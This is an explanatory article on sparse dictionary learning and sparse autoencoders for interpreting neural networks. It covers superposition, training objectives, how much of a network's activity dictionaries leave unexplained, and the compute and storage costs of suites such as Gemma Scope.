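# The limits of sparse dictionary learning for interpreting neural networks

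## What is sparse dictionary learning, and what was it meant to show?

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods for breaking the internal activity of a neural network into parts that a person can study one at a time. The methods describe each internal state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, called the dictionary, which a training procedure learns from many such states. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by working out the internal steps that produce it. The most common version is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) covers 138 studies of SAEs in language processing alone.

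### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, typically applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on the result. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one position in the input. Language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words), so they produce one activation per token at every layer. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer reads from and adds to a running sum called the residual stream.

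Explaining such a network requires dividing it into parts that can be interpreted, and the obvious candidates are its neurons, the individual numbers in a layer. Some neurons can be interpreted this way, such as those that detect curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. But another neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic.

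For some activations, there is no reason to expect single coordinates to be meaningful. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a model's input. Multiplying the embeddings by a random invertible matrix, and applying the inverse to the weights that follow, gives a model with the same outputs but entirely different coordinates. They say the same applies to the residual stream.

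Their paper also gave the first full account of superposition, a likely cause of polysemantic neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents or uses, such as "this text is in French". (Elhage and colleagues tried three definitions of "feature" and did not commit to any.) In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network that tolerates some overlap can therefore represent many more features. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, the readouts of features that overlap with it pick up a false signal.

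Features that share dimensions interfere less when they are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were densely active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

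A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features are stored at right angles, one per neuron, and the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, though the features' directions still don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues found another cause when they tried to train networks without superposition. Their example has a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features, even without overlap. This persuaded them to stop trying to train networks whose neurons each respond to one feature, and to decompose trained networks instead.

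Superposition presupposes that features are directions in the first place. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that they are. In the version that Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out, it has two core parts: concepts combine by the addition of their directions, and the length of a contribution gives the intensity of the concept. Written out, an activation x is approximately

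x ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

where each w is the direction of a feature and each a is its strength on the current input. The textbook illustration is arithmetic on word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Only the step from features to activation has to be linear; the features themselves can be complicated functions of the text. Elhage and colleagues expected networks to favour this format because the next layer begins with a matrix multiplication, so that a single neuron can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step.

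### The sparse autoencoder

If both hypotheses hold, the task is to recover the features' directions and strengths from activations alone, without knowing the features in advance. Older techniques such as principal component analysis can't do this because they return at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, while an SAE can return more.

To fit one, a researcher picks a layer, runs the network over a large body of text and stores the activations. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion of them, from a layer of 512 neurons. The researcher then trains a second, much smaller network with two layers. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list z:

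z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

Here W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and the ReLU function replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from z:

x̂ = D z + c

The columns of D are the dictionary, and c is a constant offset. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over the stored activations:

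‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the true activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty, equal to λ times the sum of the entries of z, where λ is a constant that the researcher chooses. Increasing λ gives a description with fewer active entries but a worse reconstruction.

Training could reduce the penalty in this loss without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every entry of z and lengthening the columns of D to match. The usual remedy is to hold the columns at length one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) instead multiplies each entry's penalty by the length of its column.

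Each dictionary entry, with its direction and its activity on each input, is called a latent. A dictionary's width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number active at one input position. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths of about 1, 4 and 34 million, all with an L0 below 300. Current open releases tend to be narrower. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 latents on one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with L0 set to 80 or 160.

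Many papers call latents "features", which assumes what the method has to establish. A latent is a product of the training procedure, and may or may not match something the network uses. Some latents look very convincing. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found one that fires on apostrophes. Removing its contribution from the residual stream lowered the prediction of the letter "s", as in "let's", more than any other prediction. Templeton and colleagues found a latent whose strongest activations are almost all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although they trained the dictionary only on text.

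### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows why sparse dictionary learning can work and when it fails. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places three vectors of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. The encoder takes the dot product of its input with each vector and adds no offset. The decoder uses the same three vectors to reconstruct the input. Feature strengths can't be negative.

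| Active features | Activation | Readouts | After the ReLU | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
| First and second, at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |
| All three, at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

When only one of the three features is on, the interference is entirely negative, so the ReLU removes it and recovery from two dimensions is exact. When two are on, each one's interference cuts the other's readout in half. The encoder still picks the right pair, but the reconstructed vector is half its true length. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix this case but make the one-feature case wrong. When all three are equally active, their contributions cancel and the activation is the same as when none are on, so no decoder could distinguish the two cases.

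The example also shows why sparsity is needed. Because the three directions sum to zero, adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change the activation. Strengths of (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) give the same activation, as do infinitely many other combinations, so the activation alone can't show which combination produced it. Choosing the combination with the fewest active features gives the right answer, provided that few features really were active.

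Mathematicians have studied the general version of this problem as compressed sensing. Suppose k of n features are active at once. Under suitable conditions on the directions, a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation can recover them exactly from a layer whose width grows roughly in proportion to k. Shi and colleagues contrast this with a decoder that is one fixed linear map, which needs a width that grows nearly with the square of k. They give no comparable formula for a linear map followed by a ReLU, the type of encoder that a basic SAE uses, and how well that encoder recovers the features depends on the inputs.

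Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods, which use a stronger search than an SAE does, but preferred the SAE, partly because it can handle billions of activations. Their other argument is plausible but indirect. Exact sparse recovery is computationally hard, and the network under study is certainly not solving that problem between one layer and the next. A very strong solver might therefore find features that are in some mathematical sense present in the activations but that the network itself can't read. An SAE's encoder resembles an ordinary network layer, so it should be able to read out about the same features as the network can.

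### Ways of enforcing sparsity

Researchers would ideally penalise L0, the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps, and gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly. They therefore penalise the sum of the entries (the L1 norm) instead, which makes the estimated strengths too small. If a single latent is active and its true strength is 2, the loss for an estimate z is (2 − z)² + λz. This is lowest at z = 2 − λ/2, which is always below the true strength. The error is called shrinkage, and two later designs avoid it.

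*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) dropped the penalty. Its TopK encoder keeps the k largest values for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly and the loss is just the reconstruction error. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, however much information it carries.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which lets the number of active latents vary from one activation to the next. JumpReLU sets a latent's value to zero if it falls below that latent's learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents. Raising a threshold slightly usually doesn't change the loss on a single activation, so the slope there is zero and can't guide training. The average loss over many activations changes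 smoothly with the threshold, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate its slope from the values that fall within a narrow window around the threshold.

On Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, JumpReLU dictionaries reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK dictionaries at equal sparsity. Their latents were about as easy to interpret as those of the other designs, so better scores on the training objective did not make the latents clearer.

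### Origins

Sparse dictionary learning is older than language models. In the mid-1990s, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field fitted sparse dictionaries to photographs of natural scenes and obtained small oriented edges, much like the patterns that visual cortex cells respond to. Sparse, interpretable codes for sentence embeddings followed in 2018, and in 2021 Zeyu Yun and others applied sparse dictionary learning to the residual stream of a language model, using all layers at once. The current line of work began with an interim report by Lee Sharkey and others, after *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared in September 2022. Cunningham and colleagues then trained SAEs on models of 70 and 410 million parameters, and within weeks Bricken and colleagues published their study of a one-layer transformer.

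Until 2024, it was unclear whether the method would work on a large commercial model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. In June, Gao and colleagues reported one with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4. Google's Gemma Scope release added more than 400 dictionaries for open models, but Google warned that many latents probably overlap, so 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

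Researchers have also developed other variants. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary trained to predict a layer's output from that layer's input. A crosscoder is a single sparse dictionary that reads and reconstructs the activations of several layers together.

### The original hope and its assumptions

Cunningham and colleagues start from the premise that to reverse engineer a network one must first break it into smaller units that can be analysed in isolation. Bricken and colleagues speak of a "basic set" of meaningful directions out of which more complex ones are built. Sharkey and colleagues, looking back, describe the initial hope as that of finding the fundamental units of computation in neural networks. Cunningham and colleagues put the goal precisely: for every feature of the network, the dictionary should contain an entry that points in approximately the same direction. (This condition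 says nothing about surplus entries that match no feature at all.)

With a good dictionary, researchers could monitor when a particular feature is active, change the network's behaviour predictably by turning that feature up or down, or show that the network relied on a given property to produce a given output. The most ambitious goal is enumerative safety, which means listing all of a model's features, with a known meaning for each, and checking that none of them represents deception, for example.

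Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They did think it was significant that similar features appeared in different models. The stronger claim, that models are composed of features, requires at least five assumptions.

1. Features have a linear format: they are directions, and their contributions add. Sharkey and colleagues separate a weak version (some concepts work this way), which has good support, from a strong version (all do), which is false for some models.
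2. Each unit is one-dimensional. A latent has one direction and one number for its strength, so it has no natural way to hold a quantity that takes two numbers to describe.
3. Features are sparsely active, and the sparsest accurate description of an activation is also the one that corresponds to the network's own features.
4. Each unit sits in one layer. An ordinary SAE sees a single place in the network, and a feature that takes shape gradually over several layers appears to it only as it stands at that place.
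5. There is one best dictionary, apart from the order of its entries, and training finds it. Low loss can't guarantee this. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent at a time could rebuild every activation perfectly, simply by having an entry for each, and would contain no structure at all.

The training procedure doesn't check these assumptions. An SAE fitted to activations that violate all five will still return latents and a reconstruction, and some of the latents may well look meaningful. How much that matters depends on the use. A researcher who wants to flag text about one topic needs only one reliable latent and can test it directly against examples. A complete inventory of what a model represents requires all five assumptions to hold, at least approximately, across the whole network.

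## How much of a network's activity does the dictionary leave out?

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction almost never matches the activation exactly. The missing part could be noise that the network ignores, or it could contain the feature a researcher is looking for, so its content matters as well as its size. The size is also hard to measure, because the same dictionary can look almost perfect on one metric and poor on another.

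### Three measures of the loss

The simplest measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the dictionary does no better than always guessing the mean. Some papers divide by the squared length of x instead, which makes a dictionary look better when the mean is large. According to the survey by Shi and colleagues, each of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, so each had an FVU of at most 0.35.

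FVU doesn't show whether the missing part mattered to the network. To test that, researchers run the network with the reconstruction in place of the activation and record how much the prediction loss rises. This loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Papers often rescale the rise:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_replaced) / (L_ablated − L_original)

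L_ablated is the loss after the researcher replaces the activation with a fixed value. A score of 1 means that using the reconstruction left the loss unchanged, and 0 means that it raised the loss as much as ablation did. *ScopeSAE* (2026) sets the ablated activation to zero, while *SharedSAE* (2026) sets it to the mean, so their scores aren't comparable.

Gao and colleagues objected to the zero baseline because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor dictionary scores well. Their dictionary for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2%. They preferred to measure how much pretraining compute a model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the dictionary inserted. By that measure, GPT-4 with the dictionary was only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

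Both figures can be true. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's loss is 2 and that zeroing the layer raises it to 12. Recovering 98.2% of that gap leaves a rise of 0.18. That is small next to 10, but a language model's loss falls so slowly with training compute that a rise of 0.18 could cancel the benefit of a very large increase in compute. The 10% figure comes from one dictionary at one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network. Replacing the activations at every layer with reconstructions would presumably raise the loss more.

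For dictionaries of one design at a fixed L0, Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error and the rise in loss follow a clean power law, so FVU is a fair guide within such a family. But prediction loss can also mislead, because a reconstruction can change the network's outputs and still lower the loss. *ScopeSAE* reports reconstructions that lowered it by about 0.2, even when the method had no access to the correct next token. Their loss-recovered scores would be higher than that of a perfect reconstruction. A safer measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered predictions, which rises with any change, helpful or not.

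A dictionary can also fail on one task even when its average over all text looks good. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the two names while replacing activations in the circuit that performs the task. According to a summary by Sharkey and colleagues, performance fell by 10% with SAEs trained on text from the task and by 40% with SAEs trained on general text.

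Makelov and colleagues also built dictionaries from labels for the two names and their order in the sentence. These dictionaries approximated the network's behaviour on the task very well. So a sum of a few directions can represent the information the network uses for this task, and the 40% loss reflects directions that ordinary training didn't find.

### The structure of the error

If the error were pure noise, there would be little to learn from it. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether it is noise, using 329 published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models over 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 positions of each, which are easier to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of these and tested the regressions on the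 rest.

A regression from the activation to the squared length of the error explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in that length. Predicting the whole error vector was harder. The share explained ranged from 15% to 72%, and it fell as dictionaries became wider or had more active latents. (These shares are averages over the coordinates of the vector, so they are not quite shares of the total error, as Shi and colleagues point out.)

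Shrinkage alone does not explain the regression's score. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the true activations, and a regression could score well just by restoring the missing length. If it did only that, its predictions would point in the same direction as the activations, and the cosine of the angle between them would be close to 1, but it was about 0.5.

Engels and colleagues propose instead that the error has three parts:

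- features for which the dictionary has no latent;
- dense structure, which no short sum of directions can capture;
- mistakes that the SAE introduces when it estimates the directions and strengths of the features it does have.

A feature without a latent is still a direction in the activation, so a linear map can partly read it out. A linear map should mostly miss the errors the SAE itself introduces, because they pass through a nonlinear encoder. If so, the linearly predictable part of the error should shrink as dictionaries grow, and it did. The rest of the error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers at a fixed L0, and the tokens that wider dictionaries reconstructed poorly were mostly the same as for narrower ones.

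To test whether the two parts really differ in kind, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each and found small differences. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the predictable part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. They also checked their method on synthetic data. They treated an SAE's output as if it were a real activation, added known amounts of noise to imitate dense structure and SAE mistakes, and estimated the amount of each. The estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. The method worked less well on sums of random directions, so it seems to depend on how learned directions are arranged.

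A result from Engels and colleagues does not fit this account well. They kept the dictionaries fixed but replaced the encoders with a search that finds better strengths. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the unpredictable part barely changed. If poor estimates of strength made up most of that part, the better search should have reduced it. The cause could still be wrong directions in the dictionary or dense structure that the regression missed.

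The network responds to the error, whatever the error consists of. Both parts of it raised the prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size. Researchers who trace circuits usually include the whole error as an "error node", which keeps the arithmetic correct but leaves that part of the activation unexplained.

### Would a wider dictionary close the gap?

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at about 60 active latents, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to FVU as a function of width n. With the constants that Shi and colleagues list, it is

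FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

The second term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the first does not.

| Latents | Reducible part | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.25 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.22 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.014 | 0.20 |

Halving the reducible part takes about nine times as many latents (2^(1/0.317)), and training compute rises accordingly. The dictionary in the last row is larger than any that Engels and colleagues measured.

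Gao and colleagues had needed a similar constant in their formula for GPT-4. With 60 active latents, their formula also gives a floor of about 0.19, but halving the error above that floor takes roughly 40 times as many total latents. Doubling the number of active latents to 120 would lower the floor by only about 6%.

The floor is an extrapolation from a fitted curve to widths that nobody has tried, and a different curve through the same points could give a different value. It can't be a strict limit on every possible dictionary, because a dictionary with an entry for each activation would have no error, though it would be useless. Shi and colleagues also note that there is no established derivation of the floor from the interference between overlapping features. Still, with current training methods and a few dozen active latents, extra width reduces the error less and less.

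The benefit of making a dictionary wider varies from layer to layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to 844 dictionaries covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The geometry of a layer's activations helped to predict the benefit of extra width, whereas depth alone did not. They also trained SAEs on 150 artificial curved surfaces. The number of dimensions of a surface governed how quickly the error fell with width, while its curvature governed how much error remained at the largest width. Curvature may therefore explain the floor, the error that remains however wide the dictionary is, because flat pieces fit a curved surface imperfectly. The evidence about the floor is weaker for the real models, because most layers have dictionaries of only two widths in common, which is too few to estimate it.

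### Where the error comes from

Some of the error comes from training. Shrinkage persists even in designs meant to avoid it, as the 10% shortfall in the Gemma dictionaries shows. Dead latents, which stop activating during training, also contribute because they add nothing to the reconstruction. Only 12 million of the 34 million latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were alive. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no countermeasures. They cut the share to 7% in their largest dictionary by starting the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to model the remaining error. Dead latents now look like a mostly solved engineering problem.

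Rare features are harder to deal with because training favours common ones. A latent that helps on one token in a million barely lowers the average loss. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test that Korznikov and others ran in 2026, with 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions and dictionaries of 3,200 latents. When some features were far more frequent than others, the dictionaries explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The directions were random and the features were unrelated to one another, so dictionaries may do better on real networks.

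Part of an activation may also not be sparse. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise with as many dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations. The error fell as a power of the SAE's width, with an exponent of about 0.04, compared with 0.26 for the real activations. At 0.04, halving the error would take more than 30 million times as many latents. A noise-like component in the activations would therefore look just like an error floor at any practical width.

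Very large activations cause a different problem, because they distort the measure itself. Many language models produce a few enormous values, in a few coordinates and at a few tokens, which draw attention to those tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in middle layers lies along a single direction, the first principal component, largely because of these values. An SAE rebuilds that direction almost exactly. If the direction holds a share w of the variance, then

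total FVU ≈ (1 − w) × (FVU of everything else)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, a single dominant direction accounts for about 99.9% of the total variance. A dictionary for that model explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, so the total figure understated the error there by a factor of about 890. Across the models that Delisle and Tan tested, between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction was unexplained.

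The dominant direction also produces many unstable latents, meaning ones that don't reappear when the dictionary is retrained. A single latent pointing along that direction could represent it, but so could several latents that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel. The TopK objective doesn't favor any of these solutions, so different training runs produce different ones. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second run.

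To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This cut the error outside that direction by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models. It therefore corrects a misleading score but doesn't recover most of the missing variance. The size of the problem also depends on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B the large values occur mainly at the first token, and leaving that token out reduces the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share remains at 99.7% without the first token.

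### Variance is not importance

The training loss of an ordinary SAE treats all variance alike, so a large direction that the network hardly uses counts for more than a small one that decides the output. Makelov and colleagues saw this effect in their SAEs for the names task. When two attributes that both affected the answer differed slightly in magnitude, the SAEs tended to learn only the larger one.

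The size of an error is also a poor guide to how much it harms the network's predictions. According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that SAE errors raise the prediction loss more than random changes of the same size to the activations. Later work found that the difference disappears when the comparison instead uses changes that point from one real activation towards another. This suggests that networks are insensitive to most random directions, and that SAE errors lie along directions that networks do use.

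*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, reported a much larger gap between variance and effect. Its method, the Jacobian lens, finds one direction per layer for each token in the vocabulary. The direction shows how a small change in the activation would alter the model's chance of producing that token, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. The researchers recorded a vector for each concept just before the model answered "Tell me about" the concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into the best combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance.

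To compare the two parts, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before the model answered, they replaced the internal representation of its choice with that of another item. All the changes had the same length, so size gave the lens part no advantage or disadvantage.

| What they swapped | Trials in which the new item reached the top five outputs |
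|---|---|
| Lens directions themselves | 88% |
| Lens part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

When the researchers also prevented the remainder from influencing the lens directions in later layers, its effect fell to zero.

The result calls for caution because the method selects directions by their effect on words, and the test also measures words. The study found that the model could still speak fluently and parse its input with the lens component suppressed, so the rest of the activation clearly has other functions. The experiment also didn't test an SAE, and some dictionary may well capture the lens component. But that component never held more than 10% of the variance of whole activations, so a dictionary with an FVU of 0.2 could miss it completely, and the score alone isn't enough to tell whether it does.

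One reply is to train for effect instead of variance. An end-to-end SAE has the same form as an ordinary one, but its training penalises changes in the network's final output instead of reconstruction error. Shi and colleagues report a striking comparison from work by Dan Braun and others in 2024. At one site, the direction with the most variance had almost no effect after the first token: replacing its value with the value from another input changed little. An ordinary SAE had 593 latents for that direction, while the end-to-end version had two. (The exception for the first token suggests that this may have been a massive activation.)

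Training a dictionary end to end makes it less stable. If only the output counts, a reconstruction can differ greatly from the real activation as long as the later layers turn it into the same prediction, and that match may hold only under the training conditions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, where they compared sparse dictionaries with their own method, which decomposes a network's weights, on a small language model. The dictionaries trained end to end were less robust when the evaluation procedure differed from the one used in training. The comparison used transcoders rather than SAEs, but the weakness comes from the training objective, which end-to-end SAEs share. An ordinary SAE avoids it by staying close to the activation, but devotes latents to variance that the network may never use.

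## What does it cost to train, check and use these dictionaries?

Making a dictionary wider reduces its error only slowly, and every added latent takes compute and memory. Before training, researchers have to run the model and collect its activations. After training, they label the latents, evaluate the dictionary, and run it beside the model whenever they want to use it. One dictionary takes little compute by the standards of AI training, but a set that covers a whole network can have more parameters than the network itself.

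### Collecting activations

Activations take up far more space than the text they come from. In Gemma 2 9B, the residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, so one activation takes about 14 kilobytes at four bytes per number. For *Gemma Scope*, Google's first large suite of dictionaries, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) collected activations at three sites in each layer: the output of the attention heads, which move information between tokens; the output of the MLP, the block of neurons that follows; and the residual stream after both. They typically used 8 billion tokens per dictionary, which produce about 100 tebibytes of activations at one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The whole suite needed about 20 pebibytes, or roughly 22 million gigabytes.

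Activations can be stored on disk or regenerated by running the model again for each new dictionary. For a small dictionary, running the model takes more computation than the training does. Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion parameters, and running it takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 5.2 billion per token. Training a dictionary takes about six operations per parameter, so one with 75 million parameters needs only 0.45 billion per token. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Stored activations also let them retrain with a different sparsity setting whenever they wanted. However, training one dictionary on Gemma 2 9B at full speed requires reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk, so they had several training jobs share each stream of data.

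### Training one dictionary, and training a full set

An SAE's parameters are almost all in its encoder and decoder matrices. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, the count is

2 × 16,384 × 2,304 ≈ 75.5 million

The MLP output has the same number of dimensions. The attention site has 2,048, because Lieberum and colleagues read the heads' outputs before the layer's final matrix maps them back to the residual stream. A dictionary there has about 67 million parameters. One dictionary at each site in all 26 layers adds up to about 5.7 billion parameters, 2.2 times as many as the model. The suite also has dictionaries of 65,536 latents at all 78 places, which add another 22.7 billion. These totals count one dictionary per place and width, but Lieberum and colleagues released several with different levels of sparsity.

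Training time for a single dictionary depends mostly on its width and the number of training tokens, which varies more than 200-fold between studies. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) used about 74 million tokens per dictionary, and most runs took between 30 minutes and two hours on one workstation GPU. Shi and colleagues list 500 million tokens for two comparison studies on Gemma 2 2B. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion for their narrowest dictionaries and 16 billion for those with a million latents. They processed a batch of 4,096 tokens for a 131,000-latent dictionary in 45 milliseconds on eight Google TPUv3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens would take about a day.

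The full Gemma Scope suite took over 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts the total at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. That training figure excludes the compute used to run a larger model to produce Gemma's training targets. The release contains more than 2,000 dictionaries, so each took on average less than 0.01% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute.

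Later suites cover more models, though not always as many sites.

| Suite | Models | Sites | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | Three per layer; residual stream only for 27B | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Three per layer, plus transcoders | 16,000 to 1 million |
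| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, up to 35 billion parameters | Residual stream | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, nine layers of 8B | Three per layer; residual stream only for 8B | 16,000 to 65,000 |

The resources used for these suites are hard to compare because the papers report them in different units. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as for Google's first suite, and over a trillion trained parameters. The sizes listed in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, imply about 250 billion parameters. He and colleagues trained the Qwen3-Instruct dictionaries on 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs, with 5 to 9 billion tokens per model. They call such training highly resource-intensive and have so far covered only layers 0 to 8 of their largest model.

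Dictionaries that span several layers need even more computation and memory. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For a network of 26 layers, the decoder needs a block of weights for each of the 351 pairs of reading and writing layers, while separate transcoders would need 26 blocks. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2* that, by default, both the parameters and the computation grow with the square of the number of layers. They reduced the growth in computation to roughly linear with code that skips inactive latents. The parameters still had to fit in memory, so the researchers split them across many chips. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, and limited their crosscoders to four layers of each model.

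### Labelling and evaluation

Training doesn't label the latents, so that has to be done separately. McDougall and colleagues automate it by giving a language model some passages on which a latent is active and some on which it isn't, and having it write an explanation. A model then uses the explanation to try to pick out the active passages from a shuffled list. This work grows with the number of latents. The first Gemma Scope has more than 30 million, so a single machine labelling one per second would need almost a year. Benchmarks label only a random sample of latents, but even that can be the slowest step. The evaluations in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* took 150 to 200 GPU-hours for over 600 dictionaries, and most of that time went to labelling.

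The standard benchmark, *SAEBench* (2025), combines eight kinds of test. On one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, testing a dictionary of 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B took 110 minutes, after 152 minutes of setup that later dictionaries can reuse. (The paper's text gives 65 and 107 minutes, but its table includes another 45 minutes in each total for a test called RAVEL.) Larger models take longer to test even when the dictionary stays the same size. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) timed six of the tests on two A800 GPUs, which took 54 minutes for Gemma 2 2B and 138 minutes for Gemma 2 9B.

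Running a test once is often not enough, because some scores change with the test's random seed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each test five times on one fixed dictionary. In the noisiest case he highlights, the average score was 0.094, and two dictionaries' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart. The noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes about four times as much computation. Other tests varied far less and rarely need repeating.

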